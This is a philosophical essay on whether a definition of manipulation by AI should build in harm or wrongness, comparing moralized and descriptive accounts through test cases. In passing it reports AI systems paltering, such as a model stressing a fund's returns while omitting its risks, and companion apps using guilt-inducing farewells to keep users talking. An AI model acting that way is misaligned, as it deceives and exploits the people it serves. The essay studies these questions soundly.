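# Should the definition of manipulation by AI include harm or wrongness?

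## What is in dispute when people define manipulation

Manipulation is a way of influencing what another person believes, feels, wants or does. Most writers distinguish it from rational persuasion, in which one person offers another honest reasons and leaves the decision to her, and from coercion, in which one person uses threats to force another to comply. Guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting are familiar examples that fall between the two. A mother guilt-trips her grown son into coming home for the holidays when she reminds him of all she gave up for him until he feels too guilty to refuse. Teenagers use peer pressure to get a friend to smoke when they make it plain that they will think less of him if he doesn't. A husband who wants control of the household money gaslights his wife when he repeatedly tells her that she misremembers things, until she stops trusting her own judgement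 and leaves the decisions to him.

Most people recognise such cases, but they disagree about what the cases have in common and how widely the word applies. Cohen (2025), in *An Elusive Concept*, describes an ordinary morning in which an alarm clock set ten minutes fast, white colouring in toothpaste, a charity's sad photographs and a cheerful greeting to a grumpy landlord all count as manipulation. Many people would not call half of these manipulation, because they use the word as an accusation and see nothing wrong with, for example, a cheerful greeting. The same disagreement now appears in work on artificial intelligence. Some definitions of manipulation by AI systems include harm or wrongness, while others identify a kind of influence and leave open whether it is wrong.

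### Two questions, and three families of answer

Philosophers distinguish between the identification question, which is what influences count as manipulation, and the evaluation question, which is when and why manipulation is wrong. Both names come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026.

The definition of manipulation limits what can be said about when it is wrong, and vice versa. Suppose manipulation is any influence other than rational persuasion or coercion, and that it is never permissible. Then it would be wrong to smile at a shop clerk or wear a good suit to a job interview, since neither is rational persuasion or coercion. Hardly anyone accepts that, so at least one of the two claims must be revised or rejected.

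In *Manipulation*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein favours defining manipulation first and then judging it. One of his examples is a person who manipulates his spouse to reduce a serious risk to her health, which may be manipulation and still be a good thing to do. On the opposing view, "manipulative" expresses what philosophers call a thick concept, like "cruel" or "generous", and nobody understands such a word without understanding that people use it to blame or praise. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes the choice as one about evidence. A theorist can treat manipulation's bad reputation as a fact that any adequate account must explain, as Marcia Baron does, or can treat the word as purely descriptive and address the moral questions separately, as Allen Wood does.

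It is not obvious what would settle such a disagreement. Sunstein wonders whether people who define manipulation are reporting ordinary usage, majority opinion or their own intuitions, and what to do when these diverge. He likens defining it to what the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called interpretation, which is looking for the reading that fits the practice and makes the best sense of it.

Proposed answers to the identification question mostly fall into three families. On bypassing accounts, manipulation bypasses the reasoning of the target, the person whose beliefs, feelings, preferences or actions someone is influencing. A subliminal advertisement would do this if it worked. One influential version equates manipulation with hidden influence, which fits gaslighting well, but a guilt trip can be done openly. Trickery accounts broaden the idea of deception, so that a manipulator may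 lead the target into a false belief, an unwarranted suspicion, or guilt out of proportion to anything she did. But a child who nags for ice cream doesn't trick anybody. On pressure accounts, someone can manipulate a target by making it unpleasant, but still possible, to refuse. Examples include nagging, peer pressure, and a doctor letting a patient see that she will be upset if he doesn't take the drug. Few defenders of the pressure account think that all manipulation is pressure, and several philosophers define manipulation as either trickery or pressure. That definition fits more cases, but it doesn't explain why two such different things both count as manipulation. Cohen suspects that no definition will capture the concept.

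### Four grades of definition

The families differ over what a manipulator does. Definitions also differ in how much evaluation they contain, and here there are four grades.

Under the strongest moralized definitions, an influence counts as manipulation only if it is morally wrong. The simplest version would be "wrongful influence other than coercion". Murder is similarly defined as wrongful killing. A person who kills in justified self-defence has therefore not committed murder, and nobody can establish a murder without settling whether the killing was wrong. Few philosophers define manipulation in the simplest form, and Wood objects that, in moral argument, the word must refer to facts that can serve as grounds for condemning something. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, describe a milder view, in which the concept may carry a negative evaluation but some acts of manipulation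 are still permissible because something else outweighs what is bad about them.

A definition can instead include a harm condition, under which an act is manipulation only if it damages the target's interests. Harm is one of four axes, along with incentives, intent and covertness, on which Micah Carroll and co-authors sort definitions for AI systems. The philosopher Ben Bradley has proposed that a theory of harm should not presuppose that harming is morally wrong, a requirement that Rabenberg, in *Harm*, finds unobjectionable. If harm is non-moral in this sense, applying a harm condition requires judging what is good for the target, but not what anyone ought to do. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act includes a harm condition. As Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, it prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation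 of vulnerabilities only where they cause significant harm or are likely to.

Under other definitions, known as faulty-reasoning accounts, manipulation leads the target to fall short of a standard of good belief, feeling or choice, or disregards such standards. In Noggle's early version from 1996, a belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something less relevant to the choice. These definitions involve values in a sense, since a person can meet or miss a standard, but someone could apply them without knowing whether the target ended up better or worse off.

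The least demanding definitions refer only to a mechanism, such as influence that the target does not notice or influence that works by conditioning. To apply one, an observer only has to find out how the influence worked. At the extreme, the evolutionary psychologist David Buss and colleagues have used "manipulation" more or less as a synonym for influence.

A definition of manipulation is descriptive if an observer can check its conditions without first deciding whether the influence is wrong. Definitions based on a mechanism, a standard of reasoning or non-moral harm are all descriptive, but one that includes wrongness, as the definition of murder does, is not. An argument against including wrongness is therefore not by itself an argument against including harm, and someone who rejects both may still want the definition to include a standard of reasoning.

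### Harm, wrongness and kinds of wrongness

Harm and wrongness can each occur without the other. If a bakery fails because a better one opens across the street, its owner has been harmed but not wronged. A neighbour who lets herself into someone's house, reads his diary, puts it back and never tells anyone has wronged him, even though his life goes no worse for it.

The same holds for influence. A friend may make an honest and balanced case for taking a job that turns out to be miserable. Manipulation can also do someone good. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. It is still plausible that Irving should have used an honest method if he had one.

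Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish process harm, which lies in the way someone influences a person, from outcome harm, which follows from what the person then believes or does. They hold that manipulation always involves process harm, because it works against the target's capacity to deliberate, and that outcome harm may or may not follow. On that view, Irving harms Tonya after all. But if process harm can satisfy a harm condition, every case of manipulation meets it, so the condition has to refer to outcomes to exclude anything.

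There are also different kinds of wrongness, which the encyclopedia illustrates with a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. Her interrogator could manipulate her into revealing where it is. If manipulation is absolutely wrong, he must not do it, even to save lives. If it is pro tanto wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, but saving the people in the city outweighs that reason. If it is prima facie wrong, people should presume that it is wrong, but here the presumption fails and there is no moral reason against it.

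The interrogator may go ahead on either the pro tanto or the prima facie view. But if he also has an honest method that would work just as well, he ought to prefer it on the pro tanto view, whereas he has no moral reason to on the prima facie view. Baron defends something like a combination of the two, on which some manipulation is not wrong at all (such as misdirection in a football match) and the rest is wrong in a way that other reasons can outweigh.

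Anyone who proposes a moralized definition therefore has to say which kind of wrongness they mean. If manipulation must be wrong all things considered, and the interrogator is right to do what he does, he is not manipulating the terrorist. If manipulation need only be pro tanto wrong, he may be manipulating the terrorist even if he is right to do so.

### What "value-free" can mean

People who ask for a value-free definition may want any of three things. They may want a definition that uses no values at all, and "influence that the target does not notice" is an attempt at one. They may want a definition that does not judge the target's values. Such a definition can class an influence as manipulation because it led the target away from what she wants, as long as nobody has to decide whether her wants are wise. Or they may want to keep out the values of whoever writes the definition, for instance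 by leaving the standard to a court, a professional body or a survey of the public.

These wishes can conflict. A company that relies on medical guidelines to decide what is good for a smoker keeps its own values out, but it still judges the smoker's values. Defining manipulation as making people reason inconsistently avoids judging what the smoker wants, but it brings in a view of good reasoning from whoever writes the definition.

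Deferring to the target's own values also requires a value judgement. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that developers who train a model to promote users' wellbeing must weigh what users want in the moment, such as more engagement, against what they say they want after reflection, such as a more fulfilling life. Both reflect the user's values, so the developer has to decide which of them counts.

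A definition can be value-free even if the reasons for wanting it are moral. A regulator, for example, may prefer a test with no moral words in it out of fairness to the firms it supervises. Radoilska's *Distinguishing Value-Neutrality from Value-Independence* builds on a related distinction that Matthew Kramer introduced.

### Why an AI developer needs a definition

A philosopher can leave the boundary of manipulation vague, but a company that builds AI systems has to draw it somewhere, because it trains and tests its models and writes rules about what they may do.

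The need for a definition is clearest in testing. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They counted how often the model used manipulative cues and measured whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed after talking to it. Counting cues requires a list of what qualifies as one. A change in belief is not enough to identify manipulation, because honest argument also changes minds, so they call the second measure "persuasive" rather than manipulative efficacy.

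A developer who wants to train away a model's tendency to manipulate has to mark some outputs as manipulative and others as acceptable. Whoever does the marking applies a definition, written or not. Training a model to produce true statements is simpler, but according to Bengio and colleagues it can backfire by rewarding deceptions that are subtler and harder to detect.

Several developers refer to manipulation or related ideas in the documents they publish about their models. Bengio and colleagues describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but add that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. Drawing the line in the wrong place would restrict useful products. Bengio and colleagues expect that measures against manipulation will probably curtail some beneficial educational, emotional and commercial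 uses of AI.

### Four test cases

Four cases show where the positions differ. In the first, a smoker asks an AI assistant how dangerous his habit is, and the assistant exaggerates the risks to frighten him. He quits and is healthier for it. People who judge manipulation by its method will classify this case differently from people who judge it by its result, because the assistant distorts the facts but the result is good. The case resembles the graphic warnings on cigarette packets that Sunstein includes among his puzzles, except that a frightening picture of a real disease need not misstate anything.

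A woman asks an AI assistant which of two investment funds to buy. Everything it tells her is true, but it selects the facts so that she buys the worse fund. Compared with the previous example, the method looks cleaner but the result is worse. Misleading people with true statements is called paltering, and language models do it. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini mentioned a fund's strong past returns but left out its high risks. The paper also reports that training on human feedback, a standard way of making models more agreeable to users, made paltering more frequent and more harmful.

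A pupil asks a tutoring program to teach her algebra. The program does so openly, and it changes many of her beliefs in the way it intended. This is not manipulation in any ordinary sense. But a definition that requires only that a system aims to change someone's beliefs and succeeds would cover the tutor as well as a con man.

The last case is a companion app, a chatbot that people use for friendship or romance. The app has learned to answer goodbyes with messages that make users feel guilty, based on data about what keeps them talking. No designer intended this, and each user loses little by it.

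Real apps come close to this. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 farewells to six popular companion apps. Five replied with some form of emotional manipulation 37% of the time on average, and the sixth, a wellness app, never did. In a follow-up experiment, people who read "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds after a neutral goodbye. Teasing people with something left to say produced larger effects, up to 14 times the engagement, and guilt did not explain why people stayed.

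An audit of replies does not show whether anyone at the companies planned them. In the test case nobody did, which matters because most accounts of manipulation require intention. Jongepier and Klenk cite Baron's example of a strange apology, in which someone says he is sorry for manipulating a friend but had no idea he was doing it. If manipulation requires intention, and software has none, the app does not manipulate anyone, however closely its farewells resemble a guilt trip. One could instead drop the requirement, say that software manipulates only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care over what the app might learn.

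## Manipulation as wrong by definition

A person who says "you manipulated me" is usually making a complaint, and the other person will normally deny it, apologise or offer an excuse. Defenders of moralized definitions argue from this ordinary use of the word. They say that a definition that leaves open whether manipulation is bad may describe a useful category, but not the one people mean by "manipulation", because people use the word to criticise.

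### The case for including wrongness

People also tend to stop calling an influence manipulation when they decide it was justified. Suppose a man owes his sister money and is about to spend it on a holiday while she struggles to pay her rent. A friend keeps bringing this up until he feels guilty and pays her back. Like the mother who wanted her son home for the holidays, the friend set out to make someone feel guilty, but few people would call this manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise suggests that if someone prefers to do something seriously immoral, it may not be manipulative to make her feel guilty about it. Cohen similarly observes that people call wearing a good suit to a job interview "dressing appropriately" because it is what a sensible candidate does.

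There is also a practical argument for defining manipulation as wrong. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) reports the philosophers Christian Coons and Michael Weber's observation that people respond to manipulation fairly uniformly, as something problematic. This matters when laws use the word to justify bans and punishments, since a ban is easier to defend if everything it covers deserves a similar response. Under a moralized definition, nobody could be punished for innocent manipulation, because all manipulation would be wrong.

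However, the example of the guilty brother is weaker evidence than it looks. He has good reason to feel guilty, so his friend has led him to an emotion that fits the facts. A faulty-reasoning account, which doesn't mention wrongness, would also imply that the friend doesn't manipulate him. *Manipulation and Influence*, a thesis that defends a trickery account, similarly distinguishes guilt that the circumstances warrant from guilt in someone who has done nothing wrong.

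Separating the two explanations requires a case in which the method is bad but the act is justified, such as Irving manipulating Tonya into staying away from an abusive partner. It still seems natural to call this manipulation, even for someone who thinks he was right to do it. That suggests people withdraw the word because the method turns out to be sound, rather than because the act is justified.

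### Is manipulation a thick concept?

The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in 1985 for concepts that describe and evaluate at once. For example, someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also describes roughly what it was like. "Wrong" is a thin term because it gives almost no description of the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses selfishness as an example of a thick concept. To call an act selfish is to say that it is bad in some way and that the person put herself ahead of others to some significant degree.

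If "manipulative" works like this, a definition that keeps only the description is incomplete. But philosophers disagree about whether the evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning or something speakers usually convey by using the term. One test is whether a speaker can take the evaluation back without contradicting herself. Someone who says she ate some of the cookies suggests that she left a few, but she can add that she didn't mean to rule out having eaten them all. If she says Tom is a bachelor and adds that she doesn't mean he is unmarried, she contradicts herself, because being unmarried is part of what "bachelor" means.

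Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, used this test on twelve thick terms, including "manipulative". Participants read sentences in which a speaker called a person or her behaviour manipulative and then denied saying anything negative about either. The 779 people included in the analysis rated how far the speaker contradicted herself, from 1 (definitely not) to 9 (definitely yes). "Manipulative" scored 6.93 for behaviour and 6.99 for character, close to "selfish" and well below "cruel", which scored about 8. Sentences like the one about the cookies averaged about 3, and strict contradictions like the one about the bachelor averaged 7.33. The scores for "manipulative" were much closer to those for strict contradictions, which suggests that criticism is built into the word's meaning.

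This is good evidence that the criticism is hard to remove, but it doesn't establish a moralized definition. The speaker in the experiment denied saying anything negative, and people can say something negative about an act they think was right on balance. Willemsen and Reuter also suggest that participants may have been reluctant to let a speaker insult someone and then take it back, which would raise the scores of negative words whatever they mean, and positive words such as "honest" did score lower.

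Even if criticism is part of the meaning of "manipulative", the criticism may be mistaken, and it takes a moral argument to show that it is right. Many people think "lewd" expresses a sexual morality they reject. They know which behaviour others call lewd, but they don't think it is bad. Cohen, who argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, could say something similar about "manipulative".

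### How far Mills and Baron go

Wrongness alone cannot identify manipulation. If a woman uses honest arguments to persuade a friend to help her burgle a house, she influences him wrongly without coercing or manipulating him. A moralized definition must therefore also describe the method of influence. The accounts of the philosophers Claudia Mills and Marcia Baron come close to moralized definitions, and both describe the method, but both are less moralized than they first appear.

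In her 1995 paper *Politics and Manipulation*, Mills distinguishes changing someone's situation, for instance by altering her options, from changing something in her mind. She prefers to reserve the word "manipulation" for morally problematic acts of the second sort. But she describes what those acts have in common as a method, in which the manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and chooses them because they work. An observer could check all of this without deciding whether the act was wrong. Mills uses a moral criterion to choose her topic, and it is a mild one, since a morally problematic act can still be the right thing to do.

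Baron (2003) says that *Manipulativeness* is about a character trait, not manipulation itself. She follows Aristotle's model, in which a virtue lies between two extremes. A manipulative person goes too far in trying to influence others, or does it in the wrong way or for the wrong ends. A person at the other extreme holds back when he ought to step in, for example by letting a drunken guest drive home. On this account, manipulativeness is bad by definition because it is a vice.

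Even if manipulativeness is a bad trait, it doesn't follow that every manipulative act is wrong, any more than every lie comes from a dishonest character. Baron herself thinks that some manipulation is not wrong. *On the concept of political manipulation*, which calls its approach "non-moralized", names her among the thinkers it follows. Still, it is easy to infer that an act is wrong because the trait is bad. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, suggests that philosophers typically understand manipulation in a highly moralized way because they see manipulativeness as a bad trait.

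We also can't identify manipulative acts by the vice of trying too hard to influence others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who keeps offering rational arguments to a woman who has the right to decide for herself and has made clear that she doesn't want to hear them. He is trying too hard to influence her, but he isn't manipulating her.

### The comparison with coercion

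A similar dispute about coercion produced a subtler way to bring morality into a definition. Coercion typically works by threats, and a threat, unlike an offer, would leave the target worse off than some baseline if she refused. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Robert Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day and now proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, which is no beating at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines diverge, the relevant one may be the one the target would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten at all, so the proposal is a threat.

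Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, also called *Coercion*, relies more consistently on a moral baseline. Suppose a man in a boat tells a drowning swimmer that he will rescue her for $10,000. If he has a duty to rescue her anyway, he is threatening to withhold something he owes her, but if he has no such duty, he is making an offer, though a harsh one. Classifying the proposal therefore requires knowing what he owes her. Other philosophers, including David Zimmerman, looked for a baseline that does not require a moral judgement.

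A corresponding definition of manipulation would compare an influence with the treatment the target is entitled to. For example, patients are entitled to straight answers from a doctor, but a poker player can bluff without denying opponents anything they are entitled to. Patricia Greenspan has made the related suggestion that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong because it violates the terms of the relationship between the two people.

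A moral baseline has an advantage over the comparison with murder. It requires a judgement about what one person owes another, but it leaves open whether the act was wrong overall. Police officers who threaten a kidnapper with force may be coercing him and be right to do so. The disadvantage is that people who disagree about what is owed will also disagree about whether manipulation took place. Two observers could agree on everything a salesman said and intended, and still disagree about whether he manipulated a customer, because they disagree about how frank salesmen have to be.

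### What the interrogator shows

A definition on which manipulation must be wrong all things considered faces a serious problem. Suppose an interrogator gets a captured terrorist to reveal where a bomb is by tricking her into believing that her comrades have betrayed her. If he is right to do this, the definition implies that he has not manipulated her.

A thief might tell a woman the same lie, in the same words, to find out where her friends keep their savings. On this definition the thief manipulates the woman but the interrogator does not manipulate the terrorist, although both do the same thing to their target's reasoning. Saying that the interrogator was right to manipulate the terrorist also becomes a contradiction, like "rightful murder". A defender could accept this and say that he only outwitted her. But people seem to understand the question of whether manipulation is ever justified,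 and this definition would make the answer no simply because of what the word means.

A definition on which manipulation is only pro tanto wrong is consistent with the case, because the interrogator can manipulate the terrorist and still be right to do it. It is less clear whether a definition based on what the target is entitled to is consistent with it, because a person who plants a bomb may lose her claim to honest treatment.

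The pro tanto version must account for manipulation that seems entirely innocent. Cohen (forthcoming) argues that no feature that makes acts wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case of manipulation. His examples of manipulation include calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes more smoothly. Sophie Gibert draws her counterexamples from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. Parmer (2024) replies that the morality of manipulative tactics in these areas is disputed, so Gibert's intuitions about them are not persuasive.

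Someone who puts pro tanto wrongness into the definition can answer innocent cases more quickly, by denying that they are manipulation. No example could refute this, because the definition excludes any act with nothing wrong in it. But that makes the definition less informative. If everyone agrees that a kind white lie is harmless and still calls it manipulative, the definition has departed from the ordinary usage that was supposed to support it. In *Manipulative Actions* (1996), Noggle set out to show why all manipulative action is blameworthy, but he defined it by the standards of belief, desire and emotion that it violates.

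### The circularity objection

Suppose someone asks what is wrong with a social media platform, and a friend answers that it manipulates its users. If manipulation means wrongful influence, the friend has said little more than that the platform influences people wrongly. Jongepier and Klenk, who take the point from Wood, conclude that the answer would still describe the influence but no longer explain why it is bad.

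A moralized definition is also circular in practice, because people often want to know whether something is manipulation in order to decide whether it is wrong, and the definition requires them to decide that first. Coons and Weber add that a person can doubt whether anything is really right or wrong without doubting that people manipulate one another. If manipulation were wrong by definition, a moral sceptic would also have to doubt that manipulation happens.

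Defenders can reply that thick concepts do explain why an act is wrong. "It was wrong because it was cruel" is a good explanation, even though "cruel" is already a criticism, because cruelty is a specific way of acting wrongly. Someone who learns that a remark was cruel, rather than dishonest or disloyal, has learned what to object to. In the same way, "it manipulates its users" would distinguish this complaint about the platform from others, such as that it charges too much or leaks their data.

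How well this works depends on whether the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick concept can be separated. If they can, the descriptive part seems to provide the explanation. The friend could say that the platform plays on its users' fear of missing out, and let the listener judge whether that is wrong. A theorist could then use the description as the definition and drop the wrongness condition. Some philosophers, including Williams, deny that the parts can be separated. If they are right, the explanation still works, but nobody can reliably identify manipulation without understanding the moral outlook behind the word. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, raises the possibility that people use "counsel" and "manipulation" largely to mark influence they approve or disapprove of.

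### What a detector would need

A developer would face these difficulties when building software to flag manipulation in an AI system's conversations. Akbulut and colleagues could count manipulative cues by examining what the model wrote, but a detector built on wrongness all things considered would need a full moral verdict on each conversation, and much of what the verdict depends on lies outside the transcript. The interrogator and the thief use the same words, so to tell them apart the detector would need information about whether there was a bomb and whether an honest method was available, and a way to weigh the lives at stake against the lie.

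A definition that includes only pro tanto wrongness would require the detector to recognise reasons against an influence, such as deception, but not to work out whether something else outweighed them. The detector would still need some context, since bluffing is fair in poker but not in a conversation about someone's pension.

Someone would have to judge whether the influence was wrong, and people's moral judgements about influence vary with what they think of its aim. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers found this in experiments with American adults and practising policymakers on "nudges", the behavioural interventions that governments use to steer choices. Participants judged the same techniques more ethical when the examples suited their politics than when the examples did not. The differences disappeared once the researchers removed the partisan cues. The experiments asked whether the techniques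 were ethical, not whether they were manipulative, but a moralized definition links the two judgements. If a developer asked people to label conversations by whether the influence was wrong, they might well label a chatbot's use of the same technique differently depending on which of two opposed policies it promoted.

### The four test cases

The moralized definitions disagree about the smoker's case, in which the assistant exaggerates the risks of smoking and he quits. If manipulation must be wrong all things considered, whether he was manipulated depends on whether the benefit to his health justified misleading him. Someone who thinks an accurate warning would have worked as well will probably say he was manipulated, while someone who thinks only the exaggeration could have made him quit may say he wasn't. If manipulation need only be pro tanto wrong, the assistant manipulated him either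 way, because there is a moral reason not to mislead people about their health.

The fund case is easier. The woman asks for advice, and the assistant arranges true facts so that she buys the worse of two funds. Nothing in the case excuses this. Under both versions, this is manipulation. It is also manipulation under a definition based on entitlement, if people who ask for advice are owed a fair selection of the facts.

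Under a moralized definition, the algebra tutor does not manipulate the pupil because it does nothing wrong. This is the right answer, and it is easier to reach with this definition than with one that refers only to intended changes in belief. But reaching it requires first judging that the teaching is acceptable, so the definition would not help an observer who was unsure whether a more controversial lesson was acceptable.

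The companion app is the hardest of the four cases. Its farewells make users feel guilty about leaving, which seems to wrong them even if each loses little. Yet nobody chose the messages, and on most views software cannot act wrongly because it is not a moral agent. A defender of a moralized definition could say that the company wronged its users by failing to check what the app had learned. But then the users were manipulated only if the company was careless. If the company took every reasonable precaution and the app learned the same messages anyway, nobody did anything wrong, so by this definition nobody manipulated the users, even though the messages would make them feel just as guilty.

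## Manipulation as a morally neutral kind of influence

Under a moralized definition, nobody can tell whether the companion app manipulates its users without finding out how careful the company was. Philosophers who prefer a descriptive definition want to establish what the app does to its users before arguing about whether it is wrong. Some also drop harm and bad reasoning as requirements, so "manipulation" names a kind of influence that can be cruel, harmless or kind.

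### Wood's argument

Allen Wood made the best-known case for this order in a 2014 essay, *Coercion, Manipulation, Exploitation*. Wood thinks people who condemn something should point to facts about the situation that give good reasons for condemning it, rather than express their dislike or report an intuition they don't defend, as people often do. This requires words that refer to those facts. If "manipulation" means wrongful influence, it doesn't identify any of them, so using it to explain why an influence is wrong is circular. Wood concludes that people would generally do better to use "manipulation", "coercion" and "exploitation" in senses that don't include wrongness.

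Suppose a town council wants to stop a salesman who phones elderly people every evening until they buy something. If a councillor says that he wrongs them, his lawyer can reasonably ask how. She could answer that he keeps phoning until they are too tired to refuse, which is a reason the lawyer can check.

Wood is giving advice about which sense of a word to use, not reporting what the word ordinarily means, so Willemsen and Reuter's evidence that criticism is built into "manipulative" doesn't refute Wood's argument. Wood could accept their finding and still ask people to set the criticism aside when they argue. But the finding suggests that this advice is hard to follow, because an audience will probably hear an accusation whatever the speaker intends.

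Noggle points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the argument applies only to "fully" moralized definitions, like the definition of murder as wrongful killing. A definition can leave out wrongness and still help to explain why people think badly of manipulation, for example by requiring deception, which they have separate reasons to dislike. The argument is also compatible with a harm condition, because Wood wants moral argument to rest on facts like damage to someone's health or savings.

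Someone who defines manipulation neutrally can still object strongly to it. Wood, quoted in Klenk (2022), *(Online) Manipulation*, finds it "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Wood's *Exploitation* (1995) similarly argues that exploitation is nearly always bad, even though it is not unjust by definition and a fundamentally just society could be full of it.

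### Manipulation as hidden influence

Among writers on technology, the most influential descriptive definition comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, an influence is hidden if the target isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily notice it by trying to work out what was affecting her decision. If she sees through it, the other person has only tried to manipulate her.

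An observer can check all this without making a moral judgement, and the definition has other advantages. It separates manipulation from both persuasion and coercion, because people who argue or make threats normally do so openly. It also covers influences that exploit quirks of judgement. For example, there is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation if a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than if he says that 10% die. And it helps to explain why people worry about online platforms, which have a lot of information about their users and can act on it without the users noticing.

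But a lot of manipulation is open. A teenager who nags her father for a new phone until he gives in isn't hiding anything, and neither are boys who jeer at a friend until he takes a cigarette. Moti Gorin describes two colleagues competing for a promotion, one of whom is a recovering alcoholic. The other openly wants her to relapse, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and tells her how pleasant it is to be drunk. She relapses, her work suffers, and he gets the promotion.

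Klenk adds an online example. A woman who works in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. As an expert on this kind of targeting, she knows exactly why she is seeing them. She hasn't been planning to have children or even thinking about it. She does her best to ignore the advertisements, but she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

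Some philosophers have tried to save the idea by saying that a manipulator hides his intention rather than his influence. This fits Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who poses as Othello's friend while plotting to destroy him, but not the teenager, whose father knows what she wants. Gregory Whitfield requires only that the manipulator could plausibly deny his intention. But peer pressure doesn't seem to depend on that either. The boys could announce that they want their friend to smoke, and the pressure on him would be just as great.

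Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on whether the target notices it. Suppose a car salesman plays on his customers' pride by asking what their colleagues would think of them in the more expensive model. One customer falls for it and another sees what he is doing. On the hidden-influence definition, he manipulated only the customer who fell for it, although he treated them both the same way. Klenk thinks this definition shifts responsibility onto targets and would encourage governments to educate the public when they ought to restrain manipulators.

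This objection is less damaging than the open cases. Whether a man has swindled someone also depends on whether she falls for it, but nobody concludes that the victim is at fault. Susser and his co-authors can say that the salesman tried to manipulate both customers, and blame him for trying. They can't treat the nagging as a failed attempt, because the teenager gets her phone.

Hidden influence is therefore too narrow a definition of manipulation. It may still describe an important kind that researchers have tried to measure in AI systems.

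### Manipulation without a definition

Nagging and subliminal advertising have so little in common that some philosophers doubt whether all forms of manipulation share any feature. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word is connected with several features, including deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses and being unethical. No single feature is necessary or sufficient to make an influence manipulative.

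Ackerman's list includes being unethical, so an influence's wrongness can help to make it manipulative, though an influence can also be manipulative without being wrong. The account is therefore not fully descriptive, because in a borderline case an observer might have to decide whether an influence was wrong before deciding whether to call it manipulation.

Cohen (2025) develops a more elaborate version in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation*, which treats manipulation as a cluster concept, like "game". Chess, football and patience resemble one another in various ways, but it is hard to find a feature that all games share and nothing else has.

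Cohen lists ten features that count towards manipulation. Four concern the person doing the influencing: what kind of intention he has, how strong it is, whether he acts for his own sake, and whether he makes the target a pawn in some larger plan. Four concern the method: whether he gets into the target's head, exploits her psychological vulnerability, bypasses or subverts her rational control, or conceals what he is doing. The other two are the effect on the target and how unexpected such an influence would be in the situation. The more of these features an act has, the closer it is to a clear case of manipulation, and there is no sharp line at which manipulation begins.

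The encyclopedia describes the relevant effects as unwanted, so harm to the target can make an act a clearer case of manipulation, but an act can be manipulative without harming her.

Cohen thinks a metaphor connects the items on the list, because people see an act as manipulation when it looks as if one person is operating another like a machine. He argues in a chapter called *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* that nobody can identify manipulation just by contrasting it with rational persuasion, because the two are so often mixed. A doctor who gives a patient a good reason to take a drug also uses some tone of voice, and a reassuring tone may do as much to persuade the patient as the reason does. Nobody would normally remark on this. But if the doctor kept making the tone warmer and the reason vaguer, people would eventually begin to see it as manipulation.

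This account covers nagging, gaslighting and subliminal advertising together, which no definition with fixed conditions has done convincingly, but it is harder to use. If manipulation depends on how people perceive an act, two observers could agree about all ten features and still disagree about whether the act was manipulation. A developer could score an AI system's conversations on each feature, but because the concept has no sharp boundary, the developer would have to decide how much each feature should count and what total was too high.

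### Is manipulation usually harmless?

A descriptive definition leaves open how often manipulation is bad. Cohen holds that it is not typically bad, and only seems so because the most extreme examples are bad. In one of his everyday examples, a small daughter refuses to change out of her pyjamas, so her parent tells her that dressing faster than the parent does will show she is truly grown up. In another, a woman who is running late exaggerates the cause of the delay in a text to a colleague who is quick to feel slighted.

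In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation of this sort is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another when rational persuasion would fail or make matters worse. Sending the colleague a careful argument that she has no reason to feel slighted, for instance, would probably not help. Cohen concludes that manipulation is neither inherently wrong nor inherently bad. The second claim is stronger, because an act can be bad in some way without being wrong.

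He extends the argument to cases where manipulation might seem most objectionable. *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* argues that manipulation is often essential to politeness and to protecting people's privacy, both of which are ways of respecting them. *On Manipulation in Politics* defends some of the manipulation involved in mobilising citizens and negotiating. He thinks some of this manipulation even makes rational persuasion possible, by getting people past their reluctance to take in political information.

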